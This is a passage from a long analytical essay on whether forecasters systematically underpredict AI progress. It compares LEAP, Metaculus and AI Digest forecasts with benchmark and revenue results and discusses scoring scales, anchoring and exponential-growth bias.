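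The event to which LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance was slightly different from the one that happened a year before the deadline. Under the question's terms, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, and its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Because of this delay, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

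Under those rules, the Navier–Stokes solution can't count before September 2028. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", and Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 even though AI has solved the problem. The 2030 forecasts are a better test. If the Clay institute recognises either solution in time, the median expert's 20% will get a score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will get 0.36. But the 2030 question could also resolve as "no" for reasons unrelated to AI, because the one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after the solution.

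Many panelists who gave low probabilities cited the waiting period, and some thought it made even 2030 nearly impossible. But many also doubted that AI could do the mathematics. One mathematician argued that Olympiad problems are meant for gifted students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Others thought that the existing kind of language model could never produce the new concepts required. Panelists with higher forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or so away.

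Todd, who follows AI closely, gave just a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". Todd had expected a larger gap between difficult problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that need a new idea. The researchers surveyed in 2024 must have expected something similar, since a two-year delay couldn't explain a median of 2054.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

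Individual forecasters had trouble keeping up too. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours, which would grow to somewhat under 20 hours by then at the long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year. Cotra raised the median to 24 because progress might have sped up.

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra pointed to evidence beyond that one noisy estimate. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a compiler. Cotra now guessed that the horizon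 would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

Cotra's new guess may be too high, an overcorrection after one surprising result. If METR's November figure is about 40 hours and the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be only a little over 50 hours at the end of December. Cotra's January median would then be about one doubling too low and the revised guess about one doubling too high, though the change of tasks makes both comparisons rough.

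Cotra did much better than LEAP on FrontierMath. Planned Obsolescence published a January forecast for an index that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The forecast implied a FrontierMath score of about 85% by the end of 2026, which Cotra lowered to perhaps 80% because progress usually slows near a benchmark's ceiling. The actual score had reached 94% by September. Cotra had the advantage of forecasting several months after LEAP's panelists, when the best score was already about 40%.

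Cotra also listed five things AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026. One was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After the Navier–Stokes solution, that prediction looks wrong. But Cotra had given each prediction about an 80% chance of being right and expected one of the five to be wrong, so this miss alone doesn't show that the list was overconfident.

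### How far the panel has changed its mind

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists answer on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

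Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which cut the gap between the two groups roughly in half. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as AI's most likely level. Nine months later, they most often chose "technology of the century", as experts did.

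These revisions are small for a period in which AI passed several of the panel's forecasts. Only 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. But the question was about society, which AI can change only as fast as people put it to use. A forecaster could learn that AI is much better at mathematics than expected and still reasonably think that hospitals and schools will take decades to adapt.

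In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters were slightly more conservative than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in 69% of forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. One of the biggest disagreements was about driverless cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%.

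LEAP's panelists also predicted how the panel would describe AI progress at the end of 2030. On average, superforecasters expected 14% of the panel to choose "rapid progress", the fastest of three scenarios, and experts expected 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute initially presented these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, rather than the share of panelists expected to choose them. It corrected the description after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

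By the spring of 2026, superforecasters were no longer more conservative than experts on several questions about AI capability. Their median date for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. They also gave slightly earlier dates than experts for artificial general intelligence, which LEAP defines as a commercial system that does nearly all non-physical work better than a professional in the top 10%, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

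Superforecasters even expected AI to overtake them sooner than experts did. On ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters, the superforecasters' median date for AI beating their score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of those answers gave a very different impression from the full report. AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, so 2028 may also prove too late a date for AI to beat them.

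The differences between experts and superforecasters on these questions are small compared with the disagreements within each group. The spring survey closed four months before the Navier–Stokes solution, the panel's largest miss, so its forecasts don't reflect that result.

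## Do forecasters underpredict AI in general, or only on some questions?

Forecasters' largest misses so far were on tests of language models, especially in mathematics and programming. But they have also answered many other questions about AI, on subjects from chip prices to company revenue, and overestimated some of the results. A sceptic can therefore argue that forecasters have no general bias and that people just remember the misses more than the other results. The best evidence for this view comes from tournaments and surveys that scored every question with a known answer.

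### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each result fell in the site's forecast distribution. Across all 69 questions, the results did not depart significantly from an even spread over the percentiles, so Prieto found no overall bias towards expecting too much or too little.

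The forecasters showed no overall bias because they erred in opposite directions on different subjects. They underestimated benchmark scores, and overestimated both computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. A tournament with more benchmark questions could therefore have made the same forecasters look biased.

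Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. Several computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers posted in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Prieto blamed the biggest computing misses on a temporary spike in the price of graphics chips from pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters really had underestimated benchmark progress, but thought they had probably already learned from the mistake.

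Prieto scored Metaculus's combined forecast rather than a simple median. This forecast gives more weight to people with good records, and Metaculus pushes it towards the extremes to correct for common human biases. Even after both adjustments, the forecasts underestimated the benchmarks.

The forecasts also contained little information. Metaculus compares each forecast with a flat distribution, which treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score in the tournament was 0.7 bits, so forecasters typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability as the flat distribution did. The average for all such questions on the site was 2.17 bits, or about 4.5 times as much probability. A Metaculus employee objected that comparing the two averages was unfair, because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known.

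An earlier review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), found weak evidence that forecasters overpredicted AI progress. It covered 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent and the probabilities were calibrated, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. The questions typically lasted 77 days, which left little time for a surprising advance and meant that even a short delay could make an expected one miss the deadline.

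Dillon also examined 16 numeric questions. Half the results suggested faster progress than forecast and half suggested slower. Only two results fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with the eight expected from a calibrated crowd. These forecasters were much too confident, but they didn't consistently underpredict or overpredict progress.

### The AI Digest survey

A better test of recent forecasts is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports the answers of 421 people, collected between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI reported.

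| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
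| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong solution by a human expert. AI can score above 1 by improving on that solution, so the scores aren't percentages.

The benchmark forecasts were good. In log-odds, the median forecast was 0.55 too high on SWE-bench Verified and 0.57 too low on OSWorld, errors that nearly cancel out. Only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as one unit of log-odds. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and 81% of those ranges did across the five benchmarks.

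The low forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were partly the organisers' fault. They told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Many respondents also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny.

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but only because it mixed a large underestimate with a smaller overestimate. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. Figures in Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about a third of respondents answered before the announcement and two-thirds after. Before the announcement, even this group of AI enthusiasts missed by almost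 as much as Hypermind's forecasters had on MATH.

Revenue was the biggest miss, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure, which was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the three companies' total at about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue grew to about 4.8 times that level, which accounts for the remaining gap of more than $8 billion.

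The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models' abilities were. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both rose. They gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened. The average Brier score on the three questions was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The weapons result is debatable, because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved.

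Cotra, who came third, overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and greatly underestimated revenue. Cotra called this the reverse of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. People known for expecting very fast progress also sometimes overestimated it. Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progressed faster than it has, did especially badly on RE-Bench or SWE-bench Verified because their forecasts were too high.

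The survey is good evidence that forecasters can predict benchmarks well, but weak evidence about superforecasters. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its own mailing list, and did not select people for accuracy. About 73% of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected AI to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for a broadly similar milestone.

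On FrontierMath, LEAP's superforecasters answered at least six months later than the AI Digest respondents, and their median forecast for the end of 2025 was about nine points too low. The forecasts of AI Digest respondents who had seen o3 were too high by about the same amount. But within the AI Digest group, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it earlier. That difference could easily be chance.

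### Climate technology and the economy

Superforecasters in the XPT overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so general caution about technology doesn't explain why they underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups expected green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, to become much cheaper than it did. They also greatly overestimated direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

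| Result for 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' median forecast for direct air capture was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. In both AI and climate technology, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters. This made the experts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore reflect enthusiasm for their field as well as knowledge of it.

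Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved XPT questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The superforecasters were skilled overall but still made large errors on AI.

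Forecasts about AI's effect on the economy have also held up so far. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Every group's median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, close to the recent rate of 2.4%. Most respondents expected AI to improve considerably by then, but thought businesses would take time to adopt it.

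It is hard to say that these forecasts were too low. One study that Karger and colleagues cite found a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Another found a similar fall in Denmark but did not find a link to employers' adoption of AI. Any effect on the economy as a whole was hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The growth forecasts run to 2030, so this evidence is an early check.

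An error about AI capability also doesn't have to cause a large error about the economy. The superforecasters gave only a 12.6% chance to a rapid-progress scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. But when they assumed that scenario, their median forecast of economic growth for the period rose only from 2.5% to 3.7%. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreements about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect it, and less from when they expected such AI to arrive.

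Some forecasters have expected too much social change even when they were right about the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 predictions for 2026. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into assistants and agents, but he predicted a larger surge of AI propaganda than occurred and an internet divided along ideological lines.

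Forecasters have underestimated some real-world measures of AI as well as benchmarks. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, and LEAP's panelists underestimated how much AI would be used at work. Companies can buy AI and workers can use it long before either shows up in national economic growth.

### Four surprises or one?

The superforecasters' results on the XPT's AI questions remain the sceptic's biggest problem. They gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the three benchmark results and Olympiad gold. If the questions were independent, the chance of all four would be the product:

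0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003, or about 3 in 100,000.

This number overstates the evidence of bias, even if the questions were independent, because multiplying four probabilities gives a small number even when the forecasters are well calibrated. If every result had been exactly at the forecasters' median, the product would still be only 6%. A better test is how often a calibrated forecaster would get a product as low as the one observed.

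Fisher's method is a standard way of combining several tests. If P is the product of four independent tail probabilities and L is −ln P, the chance of a product that low is P(1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6). Here L is about 10.4, so the chance is about 0.8%. This is still strong evidence of bias, although the chance is roughly 250 times the original figure.

The questions were not independent, because better language models make all four outcomes more likely. If progress fast enough to produce Olympiad gold by 2025 were always fast enough to produce the three benchmark scores too, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold alone, 2.3%. It couldn't be higher, because all four can't happen unless gold does.

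Under a rival view, each result might have had a 50% chance. If the questions were independent, the four results would be about 2,000 times as likely under that view as under the superforecasters' probabilities (0.5⁴ divided by 0.00003). If one cause drove all four, they would be only about 22 times as likely (0.5 divided by 0.023). Someone who initially gave the rival view a 10% chance would raise that to more than 99% in the first case, but to about 71% in the second. Both calculations somewhat overstate the evidence, because they use the exact scores AI happened to reach as the benchmark thresholds.

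Dependence also weakens the evidence against bias. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the average of n results is only as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, Metaculus's 69 questions would be about as informative as nine independent ones. Its forecasters could have had a moderate bias that Prieto's test failed to detect.

The AI Digest survey has a similar limitation, because all 421 respondents were forecasting the same year. If progress in 2025 happened to be close to what the group expected, most of their forecasts would look accurate. Repeating the survey for several years would fix this, but adding more respondents wouldn't.

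The best way to deal with dependence between misses is therefore to look for them in separate periods. One unusually good year for AI could explain why Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on both MATH and MMLU in 2022, but not why LEAP's panelists underestimated progress on FrontierMath in 2026. The AI Digest survey is evidence against a general tendency to underpredict, because it covers a year in which a different group did fairly well.

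### Which questions people ask and remember

People remember spectacular misses more easily than ordinary errors. The Hypermind forecasters' miss on MATH, for example, is much more memorable than their forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10, which was slightly too high.

A less obvious problem is that questions about when something will happen can make forecasters seem strongly biased towards expecting slow progress. Dillon found 41 such questions on Metaculus, of which seven had been resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. But many of the questions were about the distant future, and those could have been resolved already only if the event came early.

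Dillon checked this by including the questions that were still open. The crowd had given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, but only two had happened, though a third perhaps should have counted. With all the questions included, there was no longer any sign that the crowd had underestimated the speed of progress.

Olympiad gold has the same problem. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, so the question could be scored in 2025 only because AI succeeded early. Without gold, the product of the other three probabilities is about 0.0013. Fisher's method gives a 4% chance of a product that low if the questions are independent, compared with 0.8% when gold is included. If one cause drove all three results, their joint probability could be as high as 7.2%. The remaining evidence still suggests bias, but much more weakly.

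The same caution applies to LEAP's forecasts of FrontierMath scores for 2027 and 2030. Because they are forecasts of the best score so far, they can be shown to be too low before their dates arrive, but not too high. The forecasts for the end of 2025 can already be shown to be too high or too low, and they were much closer to the result.

Question writers also tend to choose benchmarks on which scores are about to rise. A benchmark makes a dull question if AI already scores 99% on it or if nobody expects AI to score above zero for a decade. The most interesting benchmarks are between these extremes, where steady progress in log-odds produces the largest gains in percentage points. FrontierMath was less than two months old when o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who assumed scores would rise at the pace of a typical benchmark would have predicted too low a score.

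Forecasters' errors on tasks that are easy to describe and score may exaggerate how much they underestimate AI at messier work, because such tasks may also be unusually easy for AI. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten predictions made in January about what AI could do by the end of the year. By mid-August, milestones seemed to be arriving 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. Mathematics was well ahead, but video and practical organisation were roughly on track, and AI was still far from planning a wedding on its own. Cotra noted that the milestones were partly chosen for being easy to specify, which probably favoured AI.

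None of this fully excuses the forecasts. Forecasters knew which benchmark each question was about, so they could have allowed for the tendency to choose benchmarks whose scores were about to rise. This kind of selection also doesn't explain the Hypermind miss on MATH very well, because few people seem to have expected MATH scores to rise soon.

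## How much of the error came from extrapolating past benchmark scores?

Forecasters often predict a benchmark score by taking the latest result and extending the recent trend. The forecast can be too low because the forecaster measured progress on a misleading scale, started from an out-of-date score, or assumed an old rate of progress, or because AI made a real jump that no earlier score indicated. Arithmetic can roughly separate these errors. It also shows that some of the worst forecasts were lower than a simple extrapolation would have been.

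### The wrong scale

Todd partly blames a run of low forecasts on thinking in percentage points. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 12%, but Todd now considers it equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%. This is nearly right in log-odds, where the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.7 units, the one from 10% to 20% is 0.8, and the one from 10% to 12% is 0.2. Todd reports correcting the mistake by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards.

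Hypermind's forecasters don't seem to have made this mistake on MATH. The table starts with the best score when they made their predictions in 2021, followed by their median forecasts.

| Date | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual) | 6.9% | – | – |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
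| June 2025 | 52% | 21 | 0.9 |

The expected gains more than tripled in percentage points but stayed fairly steady in log-odds, as they should on the better scale. The forecasters underestimated the pace. They expected AI to gain 2.7 log-odds units over almost four years, but it gained 2.6 in less than one year. Their forecast for June 2022 was 1.9 units too low, so changing the scale doesn't eliminate the error.

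LEAP's experts expected progress on FrontierMath to slow down, so they weren't extending a straight line either. In log-odds, their medians imply a gain of 0.65 units in the last few months of 2025, then 0.5 a year until the end of 2027, then 0.3 a year until 2030. The expected pace also falls in percentage points, from 12 a year before 2027 to less than 7 a year after it. Their forecasts would have been more accurate if they had assumed no slowdown.

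Log-odds are a convenient scale for benchmark scores, but not the only one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. In log-odds, a one-unit gain on MMLU corresponded to a gain of 0.98 on MMLU-Pro. The same ratio was 1.3 in raw percentages and 2.0 on a plain logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same. A forecaster moving from MMLU to MMLU-Pro would therefore need a large correction on some scales and almost none in log-odds. With only six systems, though, the log-odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2.

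### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) began the debate over whether scoring rules create apparent jumps. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example was arithmetic in GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Scores for small versions stayed close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply in a version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Extrapolating from the small versions' scores would not have predicted this rise.

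Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. One wrong symbol makes the whole answer wrong, so the score stays low until the model gets almost every symbol right.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring rule could make steady improvement look sudden. It counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's arithmetic answers instead of marking each whole answer right or wrong, and the sudden gains became smooth. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The paper also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported this before, by choosing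 a harsh enough score.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that sudden jumps are not purely an artifact of how tests are scored. It compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. On several tests, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. The same turning point appeared with smooth scores, such as the probability a model gave to the right answer. Some abilities may therefore require a minimum level of general skill.

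Smooth scores can make forecasting much easier for people who have them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But this doesn't always work. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that a model's score on multiple-choice tests depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one. A forecaster would have to predict all of these probabilities, and the ones for wrong options are harder to predict.

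The argument about scoring is therefore a weak excuse for the forecasts. Hypermind's entrants had one published MATH score and no smooth underlying data, so they couldn't have used OpenAI's method. They also knew how the test would be scored and could have allowed for a steep rise.

### Out-of-date starting scores

In the AI Digest survey, the organisers told respondents that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55%. OpenAI then announced 71.7% for o3, but the organisers didn't update the figure until several weeks after the survey opened. Epoch AI found that some people with low forecasts had apparently reasoned from 55%. Starting from 55% instead of 71.7%, a difference of 0.7 in log-odds, should have lowered the forecasts considerably, but the median forecast of 88% was still above the actual score of 80.9%.

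An outdated starting score contributed more to the error on Cybench, the hacking benchmark. The median forecast of 62% was 1.1 log-odds units above the organisers' listed score of 35%. Adding the same gain to the true best score of 45% gives about 71%, so the outdated score accounts for roughly 9 of the 20 percentage points by which the forecast missed. Epoch AI attributes some of the rest to respondents who argued that the benchmark looked hard instead of extending the trend.

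The out-of-date starting figure accounts for a little under half of the error in the forecasts of AI company revenue. Many respondents said they assumed revenue would keep growing by a factor of two to three each year, which would have produced too low a forecast even from the correct starting figure.

Published measurements can also be out of date because testing takes time. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and the gap before publication can be much longer. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, about two weeks before LEAP's survey opened. METR didn't publish its estimate of the 80% horizon, 3.1 hours for an early version of the model, until May 8. Panelists who answered before then were starting from a published horizon about half as long as the best that existed.

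Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen, could make an old benchmark score more harmful to a forecast. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was 36% of the 55-point difference between the two arbitrary numbers.

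The anchoring effect has held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four anchoring questions from later research with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The average effects ranged from about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology.

Expertise offers only limited protection against anchoring. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents inspect a house and value it after reading an information pack in which the asking price varied between agents. The agents' valuations moved by about 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for business students. The agents mostly denied relying on the asking price.

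These experiments make anchoring a plausible cause of low AI forecasts but can't show how large the effect was, because a number on a wheel is irrelevant to the question being asked, while the current benchmark score is a sensible place to start. Measuring the effect would require a tournament that showed different starting scores to randomly chosen groups. The AI Digest survey came close to this by accident when the organisers changed the listed scores partway through. But o3's announcement had just changed what respondents knew about AI, so it is impossible to separate the effect of that news from the effect of the new scores.

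### An old rate of progress

LEAP's median forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. The table starts from the 1.5-hour figure that the Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists and extends it at different rates from April 20 to December 31, about 8.4 months.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 hours |
| 4 months | 6.4 hours |
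| 109 days | 7.6 hours |
| 89 days | 11 hours |

The long-run doubling time of seven months reproduces the experts' median of 3.4 hours, but that doesn't prove they calculated it this way. Some may have expected faster progress followed by a slowdown, and others may have guessed. But newer rates were available. In January 2026, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days with its latest set of tasks and 109 days with the earlier set. One of the main time-horizon researchers wrote for METR (2026) that month that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of three and a half months.

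Those estimates were for 50% success, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%. Part of the difference between 89 and 109 days comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks. With the new set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Costa compared seven systems measured on both sets and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. That alone would turn 109 days into about 90. But even the slower figure of 109 days gives a forecast more than twice the experts' median.

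The starting value mattered as much as the doubling time. A forecaster who started from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours and kept the seven-month doubling time would have predicted 7.1 hours. Updating the starting value therefore roughly doubles the forecast, and so does shortening the doubling time from seven months to four.

The April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues found also appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index built from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that the index rose about 8 points a year before that month and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI separately found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

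A more detailed analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared how well eight kinds of trend predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of the four, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. By mid-2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

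This acceleration may not extend to everything AI does. The three measures that showed it (the general index, the METR time horizon and a combined mathematics score) all lean heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in those subjects automatically, which makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, where a model practises and earns rewards for success. The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change.

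Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the newer, faster one, which was reasonable in early 2025, when it wasn't obvious that the faster trend would last. It did, so those forecasts were too low. That uncertainty is a weaker excuse for LEAP's horizon forecasts in April 2026, when the faster trend was about two years old.

People are also generally bad at extending exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people five yearly values of an imaginary pollution index: 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. They asked for the value five years later. The right answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, it wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that showing people more points from the series didn't help either.

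Paying people to be accurate doesn't eliminate the bias. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff offered rewards to a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound interest, and estimated that about a third ignored compounding entirely. Presentation seems to matter more. In *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele found that people underestimated an epidemic's spread less when told its doubling time instead of its daily percentage growth.

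LEAP's medians show little sign of this bias. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown by 0.75 hours in the seven months before the survey. Someone who ignored compounding would add the same amount every seven months and predict 2.4 hours for the end of the year. All three groups predicted more, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians match full compounding. One reason may be that METR usually describes its trend as a doubling time, the format that helped in Schonger and Sele's experiment.

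### Real jumps

Google's Minerva model caused a real jump on MATH, raising the best score to 50.3% in June 2022. Progress then returned to roughly the rate Hypermind's forecasters had originally expected. They had predicted a gain of 0.6 units of log-odds between June 2022 and June 2023. Adding that to Minerva's score gives 65% for June 2023, and the actual score was 69.6%. This fits a one-time jump rather than a lasting speedup, though one later year is not enough to be sure.

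FrontierMath scores are harder to interpret because the test changed. The reported best score rose from 2% to 24% with o3 in December 2024, to 40.7% by the end of 2025 and to 94% by September 2026. But OpenAI measured the 24% itself, and o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. On June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 123 of the main set's 300 problems and dropped another five, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board.

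If no model could get credit for a flawed problem, the highest possible score on the first version was about 57%. The last column of the table shows the earlier scores rescaled under that extreme assumption.

| Period | Gain from reported scores | Gain with Epoch AI's o3 score | Gain after also rescaling for flawed problems |
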